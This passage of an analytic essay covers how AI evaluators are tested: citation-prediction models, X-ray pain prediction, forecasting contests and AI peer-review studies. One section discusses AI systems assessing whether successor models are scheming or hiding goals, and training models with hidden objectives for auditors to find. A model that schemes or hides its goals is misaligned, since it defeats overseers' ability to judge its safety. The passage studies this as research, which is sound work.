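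An evaluator could predict citations from the research group's fame or the topic's popularity. Tong and colleagues controlled for this in two comparisons. One used 541 pairs of papers with a computer scientist in common, from the same subfield and the same three months. The other used 245 pairs whose titles and abstracts were close in meaning. Training still improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points across two sizes of model.

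This is good evidence that the model learned more than which topics and laboratories are popular, but the model may still use other shortcuts. The shared researcher may have had a famous co-author on only one of the papers, and abstracts differ in how boldly they describe their results. If bold abstracts attract citations, training would reward the evaluator for preferring them, whether or not the work was better.

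### Why large citation gaps matter

Tong and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear difference in citations, and the main test had stricter rules than the training data. A training pair needed a gap of at least 8 citations and 30% of the higher count. A pair in the main test needed a gap of at least 32 citations and 50%:

| Citations of the two papers | Eligible for training | Eligible for the main test |
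|---|---|---|
| **9 and 6** | No | No |
| **12 and 2** | Yes | No |
| **100 and 60** | Yes | No |
| **100 and 40** | Yes | Yes |

Every pair in the main test therefore contains a paper with at least 32 citations and another with no more than half as many. Dropping close pairs is reasonable, because a difference of three citations is mostly chance. But the 82.7% accuracy is then for telling successful papers from much less successful ones. The evaluator would probably do worse at the harder choice an editor faces between two promising submissions.

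Another test shows how much the choice of pairs matters. Without any training on reviews, Tong and colleagues' Scientific Judge (SciJudge) picked the paper with the better review scores in 88.5% of 611 pairs from ICLR. Tong and colleagues had kept only the top and bottom tenth of each year's papers, after removing those on which reviewers disagreed most or felt least confident, leaving a median gap of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. When Xin and colleagues tested SciJudge on pairs that could differ by as little as half a point, it scored 51.6%. They also gave it summaries of ideas instead of abstracts, so the gap in scores may not be the only cause. Still, the 88.5% result alone would badly overstate how well SciJudge predicts ordinary conference decisions.

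Large citation gaps don't guarantee high accuracy in every field. Scientific Judge scored 70.6% on 160 pairs of preprints from biology, a field outside its main training data, even though half of the pairs differed by 134 citations or more. It scored 65.0% before training, but the improvement comes to nine pairs, too few to be sure that training helped.

### What citations leave out

Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as the citations it can expect over an unlimited period, but their labels use only the citations it received by a particular date. For papers from 2025, that date was 22 July 2026, about 7 to 19 months after publication. The 83.1% therefore measures how well the evaluator predicts early attention. They acknowledge that some papers receive few citations at first and become influential much later. In training, such a paper is labelled the weaker one in its pairs,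 and the evaluator learns to rate similar papers lower.

Citations have been compared to the joint verdict of Hume's good critics, but Hume trusted lasting admiration, which is much harder to earn than many citations in a paper's first year. Citation counts also treat a reference that criticises a paper the same as one that builds on it. Cortes and Lawrence add that citation counts miss a paper's effects on industry, public policy and teaching.

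Scientific Judge also predicted online attention, picking the paper with more mentions in news, blogs and social media in 86.3% of 599 pairs, where the gap was again large. Tong and colleagues take its success in predicting reviews, citations and attention as a sign that it learned a general sense of scientific value. It may equally have learned what makes a paper popular, since popularity could raise all three. Distinguishing these explanations would require an outcome that doesn't depend on popularity, such as whether other laboratories can reproduce the findings.

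If funders or editors began to rely on such an evaluator, the papers it rated highly would get more money and readers, and so more citations. Those citations would then seem to confirm its ratings. A developer who retrained the evaluator on those citations would be repeating the typhoid doctor's mistake.

The same work includes an example of an outcome that never arrives. Tong and colleagues used a smaller version of Scientific Judge to train a model to propose research ideas. Three language models then compared its ideas with those of the same model before training by predicting which would receive more citations. They chose the new ideas 81.5% of the time. When an evaluator with no citation training supplied the rewards instead, they chose the new ideas 73.0% of the time, so most of the improvement didn't depend on learning from citations. Tong and colleagues didn't carry out any of the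 ideas, and they acknowledge that the result may not reflect real impact.

### Training on patients' pain

In medicine, the patient is sometimes a better source of labels than the expert. Radiologists usually grade knee arthritis on a standard scale, based on what they can see in an X-ray. But some patients have far more pain than their grade suggests, and this is especially common among Black patients in the United States. The extra pain may come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from something in the knee that the scale doesn't measure.

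Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, tested this with data on 4,172 people. Black patients had severe pain 58% of the time, compared with 38% for all patients, and their pain scores were 10.6 points worse on a 100-point scale. As *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* explains, the researchers trained a neural network on X-rays from 2,877 participants to predict the pain each patient reported in each knee. They then tested it on the other 1,295.

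Comparing patients to whom radiologists gave the same grade removed only 9% of the 10.6-point racial gap in pain, or about one point, while comparing patients to whom the network gave the same score removed 43%, or about four and a half points. X-rays evidently contain information related to pain that the standard grade leaves out, and training a network to copy the grade would not have rewarded finding that information.

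The result could affect who gets surgery. By the estimate in National Academies slides on the study, using the network's score to decide eligibility would double the share of Black patients' knees that qualify, among patients with severe pain. Such models are rare, according to the slides, because every hospital has an archive of X-rays with radiologists' readings, but X-rays paired with patients' own reports of pain are much harder to find. The pain wasn't a late outcome, and recording it only required asking patients.

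*Machine learning for healthcare that matters* uses this study to argue that developers should train models to predict outcomes and patients' reports wherever possible, because a model trained on clinicians' labels can't outperform the clinicians. The advice is good, but the paper overstates the case for it. Goldberg's formulas did outperform the clinicians whose verdicts they copied. The paper also credits the knee model with eliminating racial disparities in X-ray assessment, although more than half of the gap in pain remained unexplained.

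It also goes too far to conclude, as the slides do, that if an X-ray can predict pain, the pain is in the knee. A network could reduce the gap without finding a physical cause if it could recognise a patient's race from an X-ray, much as Zech and colleagues' model recognised the hospital. Checking whether the network's scores track pain among patients of the same race would help separate the two explanations. Pain reports are also noisy, since two people with the same pain may mark different points on a scale, but for a treatment meant to relieve pain, they are still a better target than the radiologist's grade.

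The *Emory Knee Radiograph (MRKR) Dataset* (2024) contains 503,261 X-rays from 83,011 patients, about 20 times as many patients as the earlier study. African Americans make up 40.4% of the patients. The dataset includes pain scores and records of diagnoses and procedures, so developers can train on what patients felt and what happened to them later.

The later outcome may itself be another expert's decision. *Forecasting knee arthroplasty surgery with deep learning* describes a model that uses X-rays and clinical data to predict who will have a knee replaced. The researchers trained it on 3,026 patients, of whom 16.4% had the operation, and tested it on 4,796 others, of whom 9.2% did. The first group had worse symptoms on average, which may explain the difference. But whether someone has surgery also depends on the surgeon's threshold for operating, the patient's wishes and often the cost.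 If surgeons were less likely to operate on Black patients than on other patients with the same pain, a model that predicted surgery perfectly would reproduce the disparity that Pierson and colleagues were trying to reduce.

Asking whether the operation worked gets closer to what patients want, but it brings back the problem of the clinic's 900 untested patients. *Preoperatively predicting failure to achieve the minimum clinically important difference* describes a model that identifies patients who are unlikely to notice an improvement after a knee replacement. That label exists only for people who had the operation, so the model can't learn how the patients surgeons turned away would have fared. Its developers also took their definition of a noticeable improvement from earlier research instead of asking their own patients whether they felt better.

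Slow diseases add a further delay. According to *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a review of prediction models, knee arthritis can develop over decades, but the study that supplies much of the field's data followed people for at most eight years. Only 27% of the models were tested on independent data, and those consistently did worse on it than on their original data. A model trained on 20-year outcomes would describe patients from 20 years earlier, and hospitals may have changed their scanners and treatments since then.

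### Questions with settled answers

Evaluation is far easier when somebody eventually learns the answer. For example, a hospital could collect difficult cases in which an operation or a genetic test later revealed the cause, then give the early notes, without the answer, to an AI system and a group of physicians.

Physicians who disagree about one of these cases can compare their answers with the known diagnosis, so the score doesn't depend on which of them the hospital asked. If the system is better than the physicians, the test can show it, whereas a test based on their majority vote would count some of the system's correct diagnoses as errors. The test can't include cases whose cause nobody ever found, so the selection of cases still affects the result. A correct diagnosis also doesn't settle every later question, such as whether a frail patient should have an operation.

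In forecasting contests, people or AI systems give probabilities for events in the next few months, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcome is known, so nobody has to judge how well the entrants reasoned. Under one common rule, the penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event happens, a forecast of 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 and one of 60% gets 0.16.

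These questions also come close to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions, since forecasters find out within months whether they were right and can adjust. Success on them is weaker evidence about forecasts for 2050. A system could be good at questions that resolve within months but no better than a newspaper reader at those that take decades, and nobody could tell from its record until those decades had passed.

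### When nobody can afford to wait

Research on AI alignment tries to ensure that AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI systems do a growing share of this research. Each generation would help assess the safety of the next by estimating the probability that the new model is scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is low enough, the developers would deploy the new model, which would then help assess its successor.

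Bowkis and colleagues argue that such an assessment could be convincing and wrong even if none of the AI researchers is trying to deceive anyone. In most sciences, later results correct bad judgments. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, until experiments and relativity theory changed their minds. The delay did little harm. But if developers wrongly conclude that a powerful model is safe, they may discover the mistake only after deploying it, when the model could already have done catastrophic damage.

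Developers can't safely give a dangerous model the chance to do serious harm just to see what it does, so they rely on proxies, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. Someone must then judge how much those results reveal about the dangerous model. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgment of this is systematically flawed. Training a research AI on human approval would teach it to avoid the errors reviewers notice, so its remaining errors would be the ones they miss.

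Combining many results is also difficult because they may depend on the same assumption. Suppose that developers start with a 50% chance that a model is scheming, and that ten favourable papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that after reading them developers still see a 10% chance that the theory is false. If it is false, the papers provide no evidence and the chance of scheming is still 50%. The overall chance is then about 5%, some 50 times higher than if the papers were independent, although no paper contains a mistake.

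A year earlier, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), had made a more optimistic argument. Carlsmith separates research that people can check by experiment or formal methods, such as mathematical proof, from conceptual research, which they can check only by thinking and arguing. Much alignment research is of the first kind. For example, researchers have trained models to have hidden objectives and then tested whether auditors could find them. Experiments on AI models are also unusually convenient because researchers can look inside the models, rerun them at will and often get results quickly. People have a good record of judging experimental science, so Carlsmith expects them to be able to judge this kind of work when AI systems do it.

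He would then use those systems to improve how researchers check conceptual work. For instance, researchers could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and measure whether people find more of them with AI assistance. They could also train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones that they can still check, and use the pattern in the results to predict its behaviour on problems they can't check.

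Carlsmith's case is persuasive for individual experiments, which provide the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought experts need. It is weaker for the final verdict on safety. He accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk, and that developers who get it wrong may not have another chance. Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about this combining step, so the two sides disagree more about how far success on checkable tasks will carry over to hard ones than about which tasks are hard. Kahneman and Klein's work gives some reason for caution, since a long record of successful experiments could make a researcher or an AI evaluator overconfident about a verdict that no experiment has tested.

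Researchers can use past results to study this without waiting. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI systems problems that people solved only after the systems' training data ended, so the systems haven't seen the answers. Carlsmith proposes the same for forecasts, using events after that date. Such tests could show whether an evaluator makes sound judgments about research whose results it doesn't know. But they would include only questions that people have managed to answer, and nobody yet has a confirmed answer for a model that is more capable than its testers and may be hiding its goals.

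## AI reviewers and judges compared with experts

When no later result will settle a question, researchers usually test an AI evaluator by comparing its evaluation with an expert's. A judge then has to decide which is better. The judge may be another AI, an editor, the author whose work was evaluated or a specialist in the field. The best-known studies of AI peer review chose different judges and reached different conclusions.

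### Claude against paid reviewers

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with unusually good human ones. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on researchers' drafts before journal submission. The collection contains 134 human reviews of 124 drafts. Of the 74 researchers who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review high or very high.

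Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each draft twice, once with only the human reviewers' instructions and once with a purpose-built prompt and web search. King and Worthington then had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compare the reviews, so that no model would judge work from its own family. GPT-5.5 compared each pair in both orders, and a review won only if it was preferred both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). Three former journal editors also judged ten pairs each, without knowing which review was which.

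| Judge | Human? | Had the draft? | Preferred the AI review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | No | No | 132 of 134 pairs, with no clear winner in the other two |
| **GPT-5.5, in a later check** | No | Yes | At least 132 of 134 pairs |
| **Former editors** | Yes | No | 26 of 30 judgments |

A separate audit checked the reviews' claims against the drafts. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that 16% of checks on human reviewers' claims found an error, compared with 5.5% of checks on the AI's. King and Worthington conclude that AI reviews are now better "by every measure we could construct".

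In *Is AI review better than human review?*, Heng Li (2026) objects that an AI did much of the judging even though AI models tend to think alike. He adds that the editors hadn't read the papers as closely as an author or reviewer would, so they couldn't assess the reviews' scientific depth.

The later check partly addresses his point, because GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI reviews when it had the whole draft. But none of the judges was both human and familiar with the draft. An editor who hasn't read a paper can tell whether a criticism is clear and specific, but not whether it identifies the paper's main weakness. The drafts' authors were well placed to judge that, but they rated only the human reviews.

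A near-perfect score from an AI judge is weak evidence on its own. In one test of fiction judges, GPT-4o nearly always chose AI prose over human prose that experts preferred. King and Worthington tried to rule out a similar bias by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage after this change, and also among reviews of similar length. The editors' verdicts are better evidence. If the 30 judgments were independent, such editors probably prefer the AI review between 70% and 95% of the time.

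Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, also objects that nearly all the papers were quantitative, that an AI had drawn up the list of qualities to compare, and that the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. He still thinks AI models are excellent reviewers and uses them on his own drafts. Turner points out that the study covers only a reviewer's job of helping authors improve a paper. Reviewers also advise editors on whether to publish it, but rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on that.

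### Specialists who checked each criticism

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, used the kind of judge Li wanted. They recruited 45 scientists to assess reviews of 82 papers in the scientists' own subfields, all from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms, some from the journals' human reviewers and some from three AI models. They decided whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had supported it. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

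| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| **Best human** | 92% | 48% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 86% | 60% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 84% | 53% |
| **Gemini 3.0 Pro** | 82% | 50% |
| **Worst human** | 79% | 36% |

The AI reviewers that Kim and colleagues tested made errors in 14–18% of their criticisms, about three times the rate in King and Worthington's audit. Human error rates were similar in the two studies, at 8–21% in the first and 16% in the second. Claude Opus 4.8 may be more accurate than the older models that Kim and colleagues tested. Specialists may also notice errors that King and Worthington's audit missed.

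GPT-5.2's lead over the best human in the last column partly reflects a cap on the AI reviewers, which could make at most five criticisms per paper while the humans had no limit. Kim and colleagues consider the cap a stricter test for the AI, but it may have helped by leading the AI to leave out minor points such as typos. The best human made about ten criticisms per review, of which five met all three standards. GPT-5.2 made about four, of which two or three did. An author would therefore have received about twice as many useful points from the human, along with more minor ones. The scientists thought GPT-5.2's review as a whole was at least as good as the best human's on 49% of papers.

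### An AI review for every paper

AAAI, a large AI conference, tried AI reviews on real submissions for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which reviewed all 22,977 papers in the full review phase in less than a day, for under a dollar each. It examined each paper in five stages, then criticised and revised its own draft. Every paper also had at least two human reviews. The AI review was labelled as AI-generated and gave no score or recommendation.

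Authors and committee members could rate both kinds of review on a scale from −2 to 2. These were the largest gaps in each direction:

| Quality of the review | AI compared with human |
|---|---|
| **Identifying technical errors** | 0.67 better |
| **Raising new points** | 0.61 better |
| **Suggesting improvements to presentation** | 0.54 better |
| **Suggesting improvements to research design** | 0.49 better |
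| **Not overemphasising minor issues** | 0.38 worse |
| **Avoiding technical errors of its own** | 0.22 worse |
| **Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions** | 0.11 worse |

Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. They may have resented human reviews that recommended rejection, and no AI review did. Few authors responded, and there were only 575 ratings of AI reviews. Authors also supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors rate all reviews more harshly than committee members do, pooling the two groups makes the human reviews look worse than they were.

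In written comments, the most common complaint about the AI reviews was weak judgment of a paper's novelty, significance and impact. Nitpicking and excessive length were also among the top five complaints. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

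Li notes that AAAI's authors didn't have to answer the AI's criticisms one by one, as journal authors usually must. He has seen an AI review with more than 30 bullet points. A long list of small complaints matters little if authors can ignore it, but replying to every one could take weeks.

King and Worthington describe two smaller comparisons at medical journals. Rajakumar and colleagues compared reviews of 119 articles at *BMJ Open* and found that the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In a study by Zancanaro and colleagues, two editors at a cardiology journal rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which were AI-written, and they scored the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. Both results could be true of the same reviews, because an editor may prefer a clear report with fewer points. The cardiology study also included reviews by Claude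 and Gemini, which might have done better than ChatGPT at *BMJ Open*.

### Finding errors and judging importance

Biswas and colleagues also tested their system on 783 flaws that a language model had inserted into published papers. Another model checked whether the AI review mentioned each one. The system caught 76% of the flaws in correctness and 75% of those in evaluation, but only 45% of those in significance. One stage had caught 53% of the significance flaws, so some flaws that the system had found were missing from the final review.

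Planting an error gives a test a definite answer, much as a later operation can show whether a diagnosis was right. But the test measures only whether a reviewer finds the error and doesn't penalise false alarms, so a review with 100 complaints could get a perfect score.

Judging importance requires a reviewer to weigh true criticisms against each other. Suppose a paper has a wrong sign in an appendix and answers a question that few people in its field care about. A reviewer who finds only the sign error passes the planted-error test but tells the editor little about whether to publish. Planting an error doesn't give researchers a right answer to that question, so they have to ask experts, who may disagree.

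When two scientists in Kim and colleagues' study judged the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time, but on its significance only 60% of the time. These percentages are hard to compare because the significance question had three possible answers instead of two, and nearly all the criticisms were correct, so chance alone would produce high agreement on correctness. The kappas, which adjust for chance agreement, are almost equal, at 0.28 and 0.31. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less affected when most verdicts are the same, and it gives 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance. By either measure, a claim that AI reviewers raise more significant points depends heavily on which scientist is asked.

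### Whether models agree more with non-experts

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 language models with human judges on the 20 datasets in the JUDGE-BENCH collection. The tasks ranged from rating translations to judging whether a chatbot's reply was safe. On tasks with graded scores, all 11 models' scores correlated more strongly with those of non-experts than with those of experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up, while experts apply stricter criteria from their field. They call this explanation speculative.

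The experts and non-experts mostly rated different datasets, so the experts' tasks may just have been harder for the models. A fairer test would have both groups judge the same items. In one safety dataset in the collection, which experts and a crowd labeled separately, the models matched neither group's labels better than chance. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations themselves are weak evidence about current ones.

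Trained writers and general readers differed in taste when they judged the same passages, so a developer who validates an LLM judge against cheap crowd labels can't assume it will also agree with experts.

### How consistent AI judges are

Haldar and Hockenmaier measured how often AI judges disagree with themselves by giving three open models the same items three times each. On MT-Bench's chatbot comparisons, where a judge can also declare a tie, the most consistent model gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

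In a different task, models checked summaries for factual errors. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy by one to three percentage points over a single run. Turning off the randomness in a model's output made its verdicts repeatable, but slightly less accurate than those of an average single run with the randomness left on.

Older models were also inconsistent reviewers. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, score the abstracts of 11,513 ICLR submissions three times. Its scores were only slightly more consistent between runs than the scores different human reviewers gave the same paper, with an intraclass correlation of 0.417 compared with 0.327. Newer models are more consistent. In *PaperScorer* (2026), two passes by a frontier model over about 200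 papers led to the same accept-or-reject decision 89.4% of the time. By comparison, the two NeurIPS committees in 2021 agreed on 77% of papers, or 73% when withdrawn papers are excluded.

*APRES* (2026) likewise reports that committees of AI reviewers were more consistent than human committees. In one of its comparisons, however, the two AI committees were two runs of the same model, so their agreement measures how repeatable that model is, whereas the NeurIPS experiment compared committees made up of different people.

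A reviewer can also be consistent by always giving the same answer. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers submitted to a conference that accepted less than a quarter of its submissions. Four of the models accepted nearly all 137 papers.

Such a model may still rank papers sensibly. In Huang and Zhou's large test, GPT-4o-mini rejected only 0.5% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below the cut-off. When the researchers moved the model's cut-off so that it rejected the right share overall, its kappa with the human verdicts rose from 0.004 to 0.112, still below the 0.341 that a single human reviewer reached when compared with the average of the others. As with the X-ray models, resetting the cut-off corrects how strict an evaluator is but doesn't improve how it ranks.

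An evaluator can come closer to the average human score than a typical human reviewer does, even if its judgment is no better. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for 504 papers were closer to the other reviewers' average than a typical human reviewer's were. But if human scores vary widely around an average of 5, a model that gives every paper a 5 will often be closer to the average than an individual reviewer, although it can't tell a good paper from a bad one. Sonnet could tell them apart to some extent, since its scores predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.71, but its closeness to the average alone wouldn't have shown this.

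### How alike AI reviewers are

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue that AI reviewers agree with each other too much. They generated AI reviews of 60 ICLR papers and compared them with the human reviews, using a similarity score based on meaning and wording. The average similarity between reviews of the same paper was 0.811 for human reviews and 0.882 for AI reviews. AI reviews of different papers were also unusually alike. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in reviews of 21.7% of papers, while the most common human phrase appeared in fewer than 1%.

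Part of this is shared style, but the difference grew when the researchers compared only the sections on weaknesses and questions. The scores tell a similar story. AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Adding more AI reviewers of the same kind wouldn't help much. Even an unlimited panel would reach a correlation with the human scores of only:

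0.15 / √0.49 ≈ 0.21

Kim and colleagues paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another and counted how often both made the same point about the same part of the paper. This happened in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers and 3% of pairs from two human reviewers.

The sevenfold gap overstates how much more the AI reviewers agreed with each other than the humans did, because the AI reviews were shorter. If two reviewers each make four criticisms and agree on all of them, 4 of the 16 possible pairs match, or 25%. If they each make nine, which is about the human average, complete agreement produces only 9 matches in 81, or 11%. The AI reviewers therefore reached about 84% of their maximum match rate and the humans about 28%, which is still a large, threefold gap. It means that a second AI reviewer adds much less than a second human.

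AI reviewers can differ widely in how strict they are. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six models rated the same 150 papers. The most generous model rated 99% of them a weak accept or better, while the strictest rated 7% that highly. The models also ranked the papers differently, with correlations between their rankings ranging from 0.15 to 0.66. A conference that adopts one of these models to save reviewers time is therefore also choosing a standard for judging papers.

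### When one standard applies everywhere

Suppose 30% of human reviewers would accept an unusual paper, and its author submits it to three conferences that each use one human reviewer. The chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If all three conferences instead use the same AI, and that AI tends to reject such papers, the chance is close to zero. This is true even if the AI is more consistent than any human reviewer and more accurate on most papers.

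By the same arithmetic, the AI does better than human reviewers when its standard is right. If the paper's proof is wrong and 30% of reviewers would miss the mistake, the paper again has a 66% chance of being accepted somewhere, whereas an AI that catches the mistake rejects it everywhere. A uniform standard is therefore much safer for checking proofs than for deciding which questions deserve attention.

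A shared standard can also change suddenly when a new model is stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces, whereas human reviewers don't all change their standards at once. In the study that Verma describes, OpenAI's o1 accepted nearly all the papers, while its successor o3 accepted nearly two-thirds.

Authors can also learn to write for a known evaluator. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model each paper along with its AI review and asked it to rewrite the paper without new experiments. AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers 0.45 points higher on average, and the rewritten papers resembled each other more than the originals did.

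That result is a problem for one of King and Worthington's proposals. They suggest that a journal could publish an official AI review prompt for authors to run on their papers before submitting them. Authors would fix many real errors, but they would also adjust their papers to the model's preferences. As Turner describes the plan, the editor would also see a second AI review from a secret prompt and could call in human reviewers for hard cases. A secret prompt makes gaming harder, but if both prompts run on the same model, the two reviews may miss the same problems.

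Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel carries less risk. Kim and colleagues found that an AI reviewer repeated 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, while another human repeated 26%, so each panel would keep most of its variety. But if every panel in a field added the same AI, that AI's preferences would influence every paper.
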